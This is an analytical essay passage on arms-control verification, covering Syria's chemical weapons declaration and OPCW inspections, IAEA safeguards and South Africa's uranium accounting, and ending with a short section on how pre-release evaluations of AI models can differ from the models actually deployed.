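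Syria submitted its papers for joining the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 September, 24 days after the attack. On 27 September, the OPCW's Executive Council, a committee of member governments, decided how the disarmament would work. The UN Security Council endorsed the decision the same day in resolution 2118. Under the resolution, if Syria broke the terms, the Security Council would impose measures under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers sanctions and military force. But imposing them would take another vote, which Russia could veto.

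Syria's acceptance revealed little about its intentions, because refusal would probably have brought American bombing in the middle of a civil war. Iraq's acceptance in 1991 revealed little for much the same reason.

### What left the country

The Convention normally requires a state to destroy its own chemical weapons. Syria said that it could not, according to the OPCW's *Accession of the Syrian Arab Republic to the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023). Other governments therefore supplied ships and ports, and a joint OPCW and UN mission oversaw the work. According to The Express Tribune, a Danish ship was to take some of the chemicals to the Italian port of Gioia Tauro and transfer them to an American ship, the Cape Ray, for destruction at sea.

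The last declared chemicals left Syria on 22 June 2014, but the operation missed the 30 June deadline for destroying the whole declared stockpile. By the end of September, inspectors had verified the destruction of 98 percent of it, including all of Category 1, the class that covers sarin and similarly dangerous agents. They verified the destruction of the rest by January 2016 and of the last of Syria's 27 declared production facilities by July 2018.

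These figures all concern correctness. Inspectors could show that Syria had surrendered 100 percent of the chemicals on its list, but Syria had written the list itself in less than six weeks, with technical help from the OPCW.

Syria's cooperation with the removal also revealed little about what else its forces were doing. Ahmet Üzümcü, then head of the OPCW, described the cooperation as "commensurate with the requirements" of the deal. The Express Tribune contrasted this with a report by an OPCW team, a week earlier, on attacks with chemicals such as chlorine. Chlorine has many civilian uses, including water treatment, so a state need not declare ordinary supplies as weapons, although using it as a weapon is illegal. Syria could therefore give up its entire declared arsenal and still have easy access to a crude chemical weapon.

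### Checking a declaration without its records

In April 2014, while the shipments were still under way, several governments told the Executive Council that they doubted Syria's declaration. The OPCW created a group of experts, the Declaration Assessment Team, to find out whether the declaration was accurate and complete.

The team first asked for the original documents behind the declaration, such as records of what Syria had made and where it had gone. In many cases, Syria replied that the documents didn't exist or that it could not obtain them. The two sides then agreed to use technical meetings, interviews with people from the weapons programme, site visits and laboratory analysis of samples instead. The Convention lets a member state demand a challenge inspection of a suspect site, but the team worked through visits and meetings that Syria had agreed to.

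Syrian officials sat in on the interviews, watched inspectors take samples, and received copies of every recording, photograph and laboratory result. An honest government would want these rights so that it could correct mistakes, but they meant that a weapons engineer could reveal a secret only in front of his employer, which could then study the recording. Syria also always knew what evidence the inspectors had, so it was much harder for them to hold some back, as UNSCOM had learned to do in Iraq.

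Between April 2014 and February 2021, the OPCW team and Syria held 24 rounds of consultations. No further round has taken place under those arrangements, because from April 2021 Syria refused a visa to the team's lead technical expert and made financial and other demands that the OPCW considered contrary to Syria's obligations. The OPCW's members had suspended some of Syria's rights that same month, so Syria may have been retaliating. It may also have wanted to keep out the person who best knew the contradictions in its account. Either way, Syria could stop the consultations by rejecting one person, without announcing that it had ended cooperation.

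The OPCW tried to continue in writing, and in September 2022 it sent Syria a list of the declarations and documents it still needed. A year later, Syria had supplied none that could help resolve an issue. Smaller teams visited in January and April 2023 but could not hold technical consultations.

### Seventeen corrections

By September 2023, the consultations had led Syria to amend its declaration 17 times. It had disclosed one more production facility, four research and development facilities, research on five more chemical warfare agents, and details of weapons tests. It had also declared or acknowledged several thousand more munitions. After inspectors found undeclared equipment at several sites, Syria declared the equipment and destroyed it.

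One of the four research facilities was the Scientific Studies and Research Centre, which outsiders had long believed to be central to the weapons programme. Even in a hurry, Syria is unlikely to have left it out by mistake. More likely, Syria first declared what it had decided to give up, then added what the team could show was missing. Iraq had done the same in 1991.

The amendments still left large gaps. The OPCW could not verify what had happened to several hundred tonnes of chemical warfare agents and the precursors used to make them, or to several thousand large munitions. It also believed that Syria had used declared facilities to produce undeclared types and quantities of agent or load them into weapons. Of the 24 issues the team had raised by September 2023, Syria had helped to resolve four. By the time the government fell, the team had raised 26 issues and seven had been resolved,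 according to the OPCW (2025).

These gaps did not prove that Syria still had the chemicals. Its army might have used, spilled or secretly destroyed some of them before 2013, as Iraq did with the weapons UNSCOM could not trace. Some of the unresolved issues needed only a document or a formal declaration from Syria. Twice-yearly inspections of the research centre's sites at Barzah and Jamrayah added to the suspicion without settling it. Inspectors detected a chemical from a class that includes both ingredients and breakdown products of nerve agents. They also saw large stores of a different chemical, which has both civilian and military uses.

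### Sarin after the declared stockpile was gone

The victims of later attacks provided a different kind of evidence. An OPCW fact-finding mission investigated whether attacks had happened but did not assign blame. By September 2023 it had examined 71 allegations and confirmed the use of chlorine in 14 cases, sulfur mustard in three and sarin in three.

Other investigators looked for the perpetrators. A joint OPCW and UN body found Syrian forces responsible for three chlorine attacks in 2014 and 2015, and for a sarin attack that hit civilians in the town of Khan Shaykhun on 4 April 2017. It also found the Islamic State, the jihadist group that had seized part of Syria, responsible for two mustard attacks. The Security Council failed to renew the body's mandate in November 2017, and the OPCW set up its own Investigation and Identification Team. By early 2023, this team had found reasonable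 grounds to believe that Syrian forces were behind five more chemical attacks in 2017 and 2018. Syria never let the team into the country. Syria and Russia repeatedly denied that Syrian forces had used chemical weapons, as L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* reports.

Before 2017, inspectors had verified the destruction of all the sarin and sarin ingredients Syria had declared. If Syrian forces used sarin in April 2017, they either had an undeclared stock or had made more. The OPCW's member states formally concluded in June 2018 that the use of chemical weapons showed "by direct implication" that Syria had not declared and destroyed them all.

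The main difference from Iraq in 1998 is that nearly all of Iraq's missing weapons no longer existed, while the sarin attacks showed that Syria still had at least some of its undeclared programme. Both governments had lied and said that records were missing, and inspectors in both countries could not account for large quantities of weapons material. An observer in 2018 who had only the inspectors' accounts of missing chemicals would have had trouble telling the two cases apart.

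### What exposure cost Assad

In July 2020, the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities where it had developed, produced and stored the weapons used in three attacks in March 2017. Syria also had to declare all the chemical weapons it still possessed and resolve the open questions about its original declaration. It did none of this, and in April 2021 the OPCW's members suspended Syria's rights to vote, stand for election to the Council and hold office in the organisation.

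That was a light penalty compared with the bombing Syria had avoided in 2013. The acceptance model shows why this matters. Suppose a government is certain that inspectors will expose it if it accepts, and that refusing would bring strikes that destroy the programme. It then loses the programme either way. Accepting also costs the penalty L and the hosting cost c, while refusing costs r. Accepting is therefore better whenever

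L + c < r

With r = 6 and c = 1, as in the earlier examples, a hider would accept inspection at any penalty below 5, even with a detection probability of 100 percent, so better inspectors could not make it refuse. Syria was in a better position than this hider, because it did not lose its whole programme when it was exposed.

Assad could not have known in 2013 how mild the penalty would be, but Russia's veto gave him reason to expect the Security Council to do little. The United States did launch air strikes in response to the attack on Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and a chlorine attack on the town of Douma in April 2018. A government that kept undeclared weapons but never used them might have avoided those strikes too.

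### A new government opens the files

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government under President Ahmed al-Sharaa invited the inspectors to examine places its predecessor had kept them out of. Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria’s chemical weapons stockpile* (2025) describes the first two visits, in March and April 2025. Inspectors went to a dozen sites in and around Damascus, including key buildings of the Scientific Studies and Research Centre, took samples, and met the centre's new director.

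Syria had declared 26 locations connected with chemical weapons. In May 2026, the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* stated that more than 100 others may have been involved. If all of them were, Assad's government had declared only about a fifth of its sites, though some will probably turn out to be irrelevant. By then inspectors had visited more than 20 locations and thought that at least four might have to be declared under the Convention. That proportion can't be extended to the whole list, because inspectors chose sites that were important and that they could reach safely. Under Assad, even inspectors who picked at random from the declared sites would have missed all the others.

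In January 2026 the new government also gave the inspectors 34 sealed boxes of documents, and in March it gave them another three, which held more than 7,500 pages. By June the total had passed 60,000 pages, according to Syria's UN ambassador, cited in Arms Control Today. That is a large volume for a programme that was supposedly short of paperwork, but the OPCW is still analysing the documents, so it isn't yet clear how many of them are the records its team had requested since 2014.

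Laboratories have confirmed chemical warfare agents at one site. Samples taken in August 2025 from decaying buried barrels contained one agent and its breakdown product. Four more samples, taken in January 2026, contained a second agent. The UK government's October 2025 *Statement to the 110th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* may refer to these barrels when it mentions evidence of a highly toxic nerve agent at a previously undeclared site. The OPCW's May report did not name the agents or estimate how much the barrels held.

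Cooperation has not prevented evidence from being lost. The new authorities reported 75 undeclared cylinders near Aleppo to the OPCW, but the cylinders then disappeared. The army opened an investigation. China's representative later told the Security Council that someone had destroyed the cylinders without authorisation, and called for stricter controls on who could reach such material. If Assad's government had reported the same loss, most observers would have assumed it was hiding the cylinders.

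War has also destroyed evidence. Arms Control Today reported that after Assad fell, Israel bombed what its foreign minister called Syria's "residual chemical weapons capabilities" to keep them from radical groups. Inspectors can't count what was in a bombed store, even if it is no longer dangerous. Syria's envoy blamed secrecy, mines and Israeli strikes for slowing the search, according to Arab News' *Secrecy, mines and Israeli strikes complicate removal of Assad-era chemical weapons*. The OPCW withdrew its staff in March 2026, after the American and Israeli war against Iran began, and sent a team back in early May.

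### The munitions found in May 2026

That team went to several undeclared locations on the northern coast and in central Syria. It found dozens of undeclared chemical munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, along with thousands of pages of documents. Some of the rockets were of the type used against Ghouta in 2013. The team also found chemicals and equipment that the OPCW was still analysing when it reported the discovery. Fernando Arias, then the OPCW's head, said the results confirmed what his staff had been saying since 2014, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*. Syrian authorities had arrested 18 people on suspicion of involvement in the programme.

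The munitions that Syria went on to declare were empty, though early reports of the find could give the impression that the rockets were full of sarin. The Convention puts unfilled munitions and equipment for releasing chemicals in Category 3, as ThePrint explains, and a bomb designed to carry sarin counts as a chemical weapon even when empty. The bombs and rockets proved that Assad's government had concealed the means to deliver an agent, but they did not account for any of the missing hundreds of tonnes.

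In June, Syria amended its declaration to add the empty munitions, another production facility, two storage facilities and a newly discovered chemical used to make nerve agents. The chemical is closer in kind to the missing material than the munitions are, but the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, gave no quantity for it when she described the amendments to the Security Council in September. The transcript of that meeting is the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026).

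In July, the Executive Council restored the rights Syria had lost in 2021 and approved plans for verifying destruction. In August, inspectors checked that the stored weapons matched the new declaration and verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs. The OPCW had last verified the destruction of Syrian chemical munitions in 2014.

The OPCW's new head, Sabrina Dallafior, confirmed to the organisation's annual conference on 24 November 2026 that the 42 bombs had been destroyed, according to *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026), an article for Syria's state news agency. She added that in early November a team had identified what it believed was equipment for producing or using chemical weapons. This has not yet been confirmed.

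A Syrian minister had told the same conference the day before that Syria had destroyed a first chemical "missile". *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (Shatta, 2026), also written for the state agency, calls this a turning point. It is unclear whether the minister meant one of the August bombs or another weapon. Several governments told the Security Council in September that 19 of the 26 issues with Syria's original declaration remained unresolved.

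### Russia's objections

Russia welcomed the restoration of Syria's rights but disputed what the discoveries showed. At the September meeting, its representative said that the OPCW was blaming Assad's government for them without clear, verifiable evidence. The representative argued that armed groups had controlled much of Syria at various times and that the Islamic State had used chemical weapons.

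This is partly right, since international investigators attributed two mustard attacks to the Islamic State, and a munition's location alone doesn't prove who put it there. Assad's government had also made this argument in a correspondence of more than 200 diplomatic notes, many of which alleged chemical activity by armed groups.

It is a weak explanation of the May find, however, because an insurgent group without an air force has little use for aerial bombs. The American representative identified the bombs as M4000s and the rockets as Volcanoes, similar to those used at Khan Shaykhun and Ghouta respectively. Assad's government had admitted to several thousand undeclared munitions before it fell, so hiding dozens more would have been consistent with its past conduct. But the new government has an interest in discrediting its predecessor, which is a good reason to wait for the OPCW's analysis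 of the documents before deciding who made and hid each item.

Russia also accused the OPCW's staff of dragging the case out for more than ten years to put pressure on Syria. But the seventeen amendments show that the staff's questions kept exposing real omissions, and Syria itself caused the longest interruption by refusing the visa.

Russia's procedural objections deserve more weight. In October 2025, the OPCW's Executive Council agreed that Syria could in exceptional cases destroy newly found weapons on the spot, under an expedited process. Russia called this a dangerous precedent. Rapid destruction can eliminate evidence of who made a weapon, but leaving the weapon in place in an unstable country risks theft. The OPCW answers that the procedure must include verification and preserve evidence of past attacks. Russia also says that the organisation has no authority to assign blame, and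 China agrees that its investigators exceed the Convention's mandate. Even if they are right about the mandate, their objection does not explain where the sarin at Khan Shaykhun came from.

### Was partial disarmament worth having?

The share of its arsenal that Syria gave up in 2014 depends on how much of the unverified material existed. If Syria kept 300 tonnes of agents and precursors beyond the 1,300 it declared, the operation removed about 81 percent of the total. If it kept 600 tonnes, the operation removed about 68 percent. Both amounts are hypothetical, since some of the missing material may have been gone before 2013, but even in the second case the inspectors eliminated most of the stockpile.

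The tonnage destroyed overstates the benefit to civilians. An aerial bomb carries far less than a tonne of agent, so a government that gives up four fifths of its stockpile can still carry out many attacks. Sarin killed people in Khan Shaykhun more than a year after inspectors finished verifying the destruction of the declared chemicals. The operation also did nothing to prevent chlorine attacks, and the deal made Assad a partner whose cooperation other governments needed and sometimes praised.

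The alternative to the 2013 agreement was bombing. American pilots would have had to find the chemical stores, and hitting a full one could have spread poison over people nearby. Any weapons that survived would have stayed in a country where the Islamic State was seizing territory and later used mustard agent. Strikes might have weakened Assad or deterred further attacks, but the 2017 strikes did not prevent the Douma attack a year later. Removing 1,300 tonnes of chemicals was probably the better outcome, even though Syria hid part of its arsenal.

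The inspections also helped later. Syria remained bound by the Convention after the government that had joined it fell, and when the new authorities opened the sites in 2025, the OPCW had eleven years of interviews, samples and contradictions to guide its search. The OPCW had never certified Syria's declaration as complete, so a government that relied on its findings would have known that Syria had surrendered its declared weapons, but that no one could confirm it had declared them all.

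## Inspection terms that made concealment harder

By the time chemical inspectors reached Syria, nuclear inspectors had spent twenty years working on the same weakness. Iraq had built secret enrichment plants while the IAEA was regularly checking the nuclear material Iraq declared. From 1993, the agency changed what its inspectors could ask for, where they could go and what evidence they could use.

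### What accounting missed

Carlson explains that under an item-specific safeguards agreement, inspectors watch only the plants and materials on a list, as they still do in India, Israel and Pakistan. Comprehensive agreements also let the IAEA investigate undeclared places, but before 1991 its inspectors mostly counted declared material at declared plants.

Counting makes it hard to steal from a declared stock. An actor with something to hide can avoid this problem by building a separate supply chain, with its own ore and plants. Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, gives an example from Iraq, where he was an inspector. A fertiliser plant at Al Qaim turned out to be a major undeclared producer of yellowcake, the refined ore used to make nuclear material. The United States knew about it before the Gulf War, but the IAEA did not.

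In a training video by PNNL, an American government laboratory, the former IAEA official Demetrius Perricos recalls his colleagues concluding from Iraq and North Korea that "correctness is not good enough". According to Mayhew (2023), an advisory group suggested in April 1993 that the agency routinely take environmental samples. At the end of that year, the IAEA started Programme 93+2, named for the two years its planners allowed for it.

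*Strengthened safeguards system progress report* recounts that the IAEA split the programme in two in 1995 because nobody knew how soon states would approve all of it. Part 1 contained measures that existing agreements permitted, such as environmental sampling and satellite images. Part 2 needed new legal authority because it would give inspectors information about, and access to, all the stages of a country's nuclear industry that the IAEA lists, from mines to waste. In May 1997 the IAEA's Board approved a model text for Part 2, the Additional Protocol, which applies only in states that choose to adopt it.

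### What the new measures catch and miss

Environmental sampling works against operators who remove material before inspectors arrive or use a declared plant in undeclared ways. Laboratories can measure the enrichment of a single uranium particle. If a plant has declared only 5 percent enrichment and an inspector's cloth picks up a particle at 20 percent, the operator has to explain the discrepancy. North Korea learned from its plutonium samples in 1992, when the method was still new to safeguards, that sampling could reveal discrepancies with a state's declarations.

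Inspectors can learn little from a particle about how much material there was or where the rest went. In February 2019, IAEA samples from an Iranian warehouse contained particles of nuclear material, and two years later Iran had still not credibly explained them, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *The IAEA's Latest Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2021). Particles can also have an innocent source. Kelley describes how inspectors in South Africa unexpectedly found highly enriched uranium at a firing site, then traced it to a workshop that had handled both enriched and natural uranium. Sampling also misses weapons work that involves no nuclear material, such as designing a bomb on a computer.

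The protocol's wider declarations cover some of that work. A state must describe its nuclear research even where no nuclear material is present, every building on its nuclear sites, its uranium mines, and its production and export of specialised equipment such as centrifuge parts. Before the protocol, a state could lawfully say nothing about a factory making centrifuge parts until uranium reached the centrifuges. Now it has to declare the factory or lie about it, and inspectors can check its declaration against customs records and satellite images. But the state still writes the declaration, so it can leave out a factory that nobody outside knows about.

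The protocol lets inspectors follow up these declarations with 24 hours' notice for most visits, and only two hours' notice for another building on a site they are already visiting. Whether such short notice prevents concealment depends on how long the clean-up takes. Two hours is enough to drive away a box of papers or wipe a computer, as Iraqi officials often did, but not to dismantle a row of centrifuges and remove every trace of uranium.

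The access is also limited. The IAEA is not allowed to check every entry in the wider declaration mechanically or systematically. The protocol entitles inspectors to take environmental samples at a place the state has not declared, but a state that can't let them in may offer samples from nearby instead. A state may therefore be able to keep inspectors out of the room where it is hiding something, though it has to explain why.

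The IAEA decides where to use this access based on outside information, which it now routinely compares with states' declarations. This makes concealment harder for a state that relies on controlling the paperwork, as information from suppliers and a defector showed in Iraq. But governments share intelligence selectively, and some of it is wrong. An accused state can also dismiss the intelligence as an enemy's fabrication, as North Korea did, so the agency needs its own supporting evidence.

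### What South Africa declared in 1991

South Africa gave inspectors far more help than Iraq or North Korea had, but still kept a large secret from them for 16 months. Between 1979 and 1989 it built six nuclear bombs. Throughout that time, IAEA inspectors were visiting a research reactor, a laboratory complex and, later, a power station under item-specific agreements, but the bombs were elsewhere. According to Kelley, nobody ever found weapons work at any of the inspected sites.

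In February 1990, President F. W. de Klerk ordered officials to dismantle the bombs. They melted down the uranium and returned the last of it to the state-owned Atomic Energy Corporation on the night of 5 September 1991. South Africa had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty that July, and its comprehensive safeguards agreement took effect on 16 September. In October, South Africa declared several hundred kilograms of highly enriched uranium without saying what the uranium had been for.

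Stumpf (1995), the Atomic Energy Corporation official who chaired the dismantling committee, argues that South Africa had no duty to disclose its former weapons, because the treaty applied only from the time the country joined, when the weapons no longer existed. Kelley agrees about the legal position. South Africa's declaration could therefore be correct and complete while concealing that the country had ever built a bomb.

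Inspectors came close to discovering South Africa's nuclear test shafts in 1992. They asked to see Vastrap, an air force target range in the Kalahari Desert, and found a corrugated metal building about 20 metres wide, which officials told them was a store and workshop. The inspectors took environmental samples, and the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reports no evidence that anyone had tested a nuclear device there. South Africa had indeed never carried out a test at Vastrap, but it had dug two test shafts there in the 1970s, and Stumpf recounts that in 1987 it put up a corrugated iron shed over one of them. The inspectors had probably stood in that shed. Their samples could not reveal the shaft's purpose, because an unused shaft contains no particles from a nuclear explosion.

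De Klerk disclosed the programme to parliament on 24 March 1993 and invited the IAEA to examine it. By then, the agency had spent more than a year checking whether South Africa had declared all its enriched uranium.

### How inspectors balanced the uranium

Enrichment separates natural uranium into a small amount rich in uranium-235, the isotope that bombs need, and a much larger amount of depleted uranium. The process neither creates nor destroys uranium-235, so inspectors can write

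uranium-235 in the feed = uranium-235 in the enriched product + uranium-235 in the depleted uranium + losses

If the right-hand side is too small, the missing uranium-235 may be in a hidden bomb, or somebody may have measured badly.

Suppose a plant takes in 100 tonnes of natural uranium, which contains about 711 kilograms of uranium-235. If the depleted uranium still contains 0.45 percent uranium-235, the plant can make about 292 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent. That product contains 262 kilograms of the uranium-235, and the depleted uranium contains the other 449 kilograms. A 10 percent error in measuring the uranium-235 in the depleted uranium would be about 45 kilograms, or most of what a simple bomb needs.

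South Africa's pilot enrichment plant had this problem. Stumpf says its more than 270 cylinders of depleted uranium contained far more uranium-235 than the bomb material did. The operators had thought the depleted uranium almost worthless, so they had neither mixed the contents of each cylinder evenly nor analysed them precisely. In August 1979, a chemical reaction inside the plant had also caused a massive loss of gas. When the inspectors first calculated the balance, the figures did not match.

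The inspectors thought the operating records South Africa initially offered were insufficient and asked for more. South Africa added accounting records, its own past estimates of missing material, and electricity consumption since 1980. An enrichment plant cannot run without power, so heavy consumption in a month with little declared output would look suspicious. The standard agreement requires a state to keep records for only five years, but many of South Africa's went back to the mid-1970s. The inspectors checked the records at random for consistency, and in more detail for periods when production had risen or fallen.

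South Africa refused to hand over the shipping papers for imported uranium, to protect its suppliers. The papers mattered because a plant that secretly starts with imported low-enriched uranium can make more bomb material than one that starts with natural uranium. The inspectors analysed samples instead and found no evidence that South Africa's plant had done this.

The discrepancy shrank after inspectors made further visits and looked more closely at the plant's shutdowns. They also separately estimated how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have produced, given its operating history and chemical losses. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) concludes that both the balance and the plant's capacity were consistent with the declared amount. An audit of transfers indicated that all the highly enriched uranium supplied for weapons had come back.

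### What remained uncertain

"Consistent" leaves room for error, and the 1993 report gives no margin in kilograms. *Highly enriched uranium production for South African nuclear weapons* (Cochran, 1994), an outside estimate, put production at 735 kilograms, give or take 53, counted as if all of it were enriched to 90 percent. That would have been enough for 12 Hiroshima-type bombs, at about 61 kilograms each, while South Africa said it had built only six. Much of the difference has an innocent explanation, since the surplus was apparently less enriched and the plant also made reactor fuel. But the 53-kilogram margin is nearly enough for one bomb, so an estimate of this kind could not rule out one hidden weapon.

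South Africa had kept no records of the natural and depleted uranium it transferred to the weapons programme, or of how it dismantled its first device. For the other bombs, inspectors checked the identification numbers on surviving parts against the construction logbooks, and the numbers matched. There was also a discrepancy at a larger plant, which made low-enriched uranium for power stations. The IAEA gave this discrepancy lower priority, and Heinonen (2014) notes in *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* that work on it continued after the 1993 report.

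The timing of the document destruction looks suspicious. De Klerk ordered officials to destroy the programme's papers on 17 March 1993, they finished on 23 March, and he told parliament the next day. Observers would surely have treated the same sequence in Baghdad as a cover-up. But papers that explain how to build a bomb are dangerous to keep, and the inspectors recommended destroying the remaining archive after three months. In the late 1990s the IAEA lost its own files on the daily work in South Africa, and some of them were shredded when they turned up in 2008, according to Kelley. A historian would have trouble repeating the check.

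### Why South Africa's motives mattered

Stumpf says South Africa dismantled its bombs because they had lost their purpose. It had built them as a deterrent while it was isolated over apartheid and worried about Soviet-backed Cuban troops in Angola. By the end of the 1980s that threat had receded, and joining the treaty promised better relations abroad. Stumpf had helped run the programme's closure and had an interest in making the government look principled, but the government's actions fit his account, since it took the bombs apart before any inspector asked about them.

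The decision to disclose the programme came more from pressure. According to Nuclear Weapon Archive, a website on the history of nuclear weapons, inspectors suspected the origin of the declared uranium straight away, and hints of their findings leaked. By late 1992 the African National Congress, the liberation movement that would soon win power, was pressing the government to disclose everything.

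In the acceptance model, a government that no longer wants its programme has a V close to zero, or below zero if the weapons have become a burden. It gains little by hiding one bomb and risks a lot if inspectors find it. Inspectors can't measure V, but they can see whether a government behaves as if V were low. North Korea and later South Africa gave the IAEA standing invitations to visit. North Korea stopped honouring its invitation when inspectors wanted samples from two suspicious sites, whereas South Africa let them into every place they asked to see.

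South Africa's motives also affected how other governments treated the remaining gaps. South Africa was allowed to keep hundreds of kilograms of weapon-usable uranium under safeguards, while foreign governments insisted on removing Iraq's. Kelley attributes the difference to trust. That trust was reasonable, but it means the South African result rests partly on a political judgement about what the government wanted. The same amount of unexplained material would have been much more worrying in a country with a reason to keep a bomb. Even in South Africa's case, the IAEA did not conclude until 2010 that all nuclear material was in peaceful use.

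### Letting inspectors in without showing them everything

South Africa set two limits on the investigation of its weapons programme. Inspectors could not ask about foreign suppliers, who might face prosecution for breaking sanctions, or about the military systems that would have carried the bombs. Kelley considers both limits reasonable and says neither prevented the inspectors from reaching a conclusion.

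Managed access applies the same idea to a single building. The Additional Protocol allows it as a way to protect commercial secrets, security arrangements and information that would help others build weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention has similar rules, and Australia's law implementing them has a separate section on managed access (Australian Government, 1994). A site manager may cover equipment, remove sensitive papers, log off computers, or limit chemical analysis to checking whether banned substances are present.

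The convention also permits random selective access, in which the site limits how many rooms inspectors enter but the inspectors choose which ones. As when 20 of 130 locations are drawn at random, most of the site stays private, but anyone hiding something still faces a serious risk of exposure.

A hider can abuse managed access by declaring that the incriminating room contains trade secrets. The rules therefore require a state that withholds something to make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question another way. This works well when another way exists. From 1996 to 2002, Russia and the United States worked with the IAEA on devices that would measure a secret weapon component and show inspectors only whether it met an agreed standard. Kelley reports that the two governments never used the system because they judged that the risk of leaking design information to foreign inspectors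 was too great.

### The inspection nobody has requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspection looks like the strongest inspection right in arms control. Any member state can request one at any place in another member state, declared or not, and the accused state may not refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. The accused state may use managed access, and it can wait up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country before letting them inside the perimeter. During that time, the inspectors can watch the exits for vehicles carrying evidence away.

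As far as the public record shows, no state has requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) considers such a request after the attack on Douma and describes it in the subtitle as "uncharted territory". By 2002, the United States had accused Iran of violating the convention, but it had not requested an inspection there either.

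A government has good reasons to hesitate before requesting an inspection. It may have to reveal how it learned of a suspicious site, and the accused state might request an inspection in return. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused state can also claim that they cleared it. But the right to request inspections deters few hiders if nobody uses it. If a hider thinks there is a 2 percent chance of a request and an 80 percent chance that inspectors would then find its weapons, it will put its overall chance of being caught at only 1.6 percent.

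The IAEA's right to conduct special inspections has weakened in much the same way. Kelley counts only two attempts, in Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993, and argues that the agency has in practice forfeited the right by not using it. The agency prefers "transparency visits", which both sides can describe as voluntary. These cause fewer diplomatic crises but require the state's agreement.

### When a state withdraws its consent

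The Additional Protocol is also voluntary, and some states with comprehensive safeguards have not adopted it. Hiroshima for Peace cites IAEA figures from June 2022 showing 26 states that had a comprehensive agreement and a tailored inspection plan approved by the agency, but not the protocol. In these states, inspectors can take environmental samples at the places they may already visit, but they lack the wider declarations and the access that goes with them.

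Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021, having counted it among its "voluntary transparency measures" in a letter quoted by the IAEA (2021). After the United States and Israel bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran kept inspectors out of them. Its highly enriched uranium was still unaccounted for in November 2026, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026). *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (Associated Press, 2026) puts the last known stockpile at 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60 percent, and reports Iran's position that talks on monitoring cannot proceed under American threats of further attack.

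Inspectors also can't punish anyone. They report to governments, which may disagree about the evidence or have an ally to protect, as Russia did over Syria. In June 2026 the IAEA's Board insisted in a resolution that Iran grant access. By September, four Western governments were complaining that Iran had disregarded it (UK Government, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, 2026).

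### Features worth keeping

The history of these regimes supports letting inspectors choose their own targets, because that makes even limited access risky for a hider. But inspectors who choose the right building can still misread it, as they probably did at Vastrap. They also need evidence that the inspected party did not select or produce, such as samples, satellite images and suppliers' invoices. Each of these can miss things that another would catch.

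Records that have to agree with one another help inspectors even when the inspected party wrote them. To hide a bomb's worth of uranium, South Africa would have had to falsify its figures for feed, output, depleted uranium and electricity so that they still matched over many years. Suppose each of these four sets of records independently had a 30 percent chance of exposing the fraud. Inspectors would then have about a 76 percent chance of catching it. A forger who altered all four together could reduce that chance a good deal, so it helps if an outsider, such as an electricity company, holds one set.

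Continuous monitoring spares inspectors much of this reconstruction. Stumpf says the IAEA took 21 months to reach its verdict on South Africa's uranium, even with thousands of old records and a cooperative government. If cameras and seals have worked without interruption, inspectors only need to account for what happened since their last visit. After a long gap in monitoring, they may have to work out the history again from whatever evidence the state still has and is willing to show.

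That makes shutting inspectors out attractive to a hider, unless it is penalized for doing so. In the acceptance model, with B = 10, c = 1, and r and V at zero, a hider refuses inspection once it expects a detection probability above 0.45, because if exposed it would lose the benefit and incur a penalty of 10. If it can expel the inspectors whenever they get close to exposing it, and then loses the benefit but incurs a penalty of only 2, its threshold rises to 9/12, or 0.75, and many inspections that would have deterred it no longer do. Penalizing obstruction as heavily as a proven violation would bring the threshold back to 0.45. It would also punish an honest government that shut inspectors out because it feared spying, so the penalty is fair only if managed access has first given that government another way to protect its secrets.

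## Which AI model testers receive, and when

An AI model can change within days of a test, whereas a sealed canister of plutonium holds much the same material a month after inspectors measure it. The developer may also be running several other versions of the model at the same time. An evaluator's report therefore covers one version with one set of filters and tools, and readers have to judge how far the results apply to the model people use.

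### How the tested model can differ from the one in use

Evaluators who test before release often receive an earlier checkpoint of the model. If that checkpoint fails at a dangerous task, the released version might still succeed, because the developer kept training the model. The extra training can also make the model refuse more or fewer requests.

The filters may differ too. If filters block every harmful request during a test, a clean result shows little about what someone could do after bypassing the filters or stealing the weights. If evaluators test without filters, they learn what the model can do but not whether the filters work. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), outside organisations tested the company's models for dangerous skills in biology and cyberattacks both with and without safeguards.

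A model can do more when it can browse the web and run programs than it can in a plain chat window. The computing budget also matters because it limits how many times the model can try. Suppose a model has a 5 percent chance of writing a working cyberattack on each independent attempt. An evaluator who lets it try once will probably see it fail, but an attacker who lets it try 50 times has about a 92 percent chance of at least one success. A test that finds one agent safe also would not show what thousands could do together. OpenAI set 10,000 AI agents to work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese press account.

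Even a test of the exact version on sale goes out of date when the developer updates the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights and train it further, so a test that finds no danger in the original doesn't show what altered copies could do. OpenAI tried to estimate the worst case for its open-weight gpt-oss models by training them as a malicious user might. It asked outside assessors to review this work rather than repeat it, because few organisations beyond the major AI companies have the necessary equipment and expertise.

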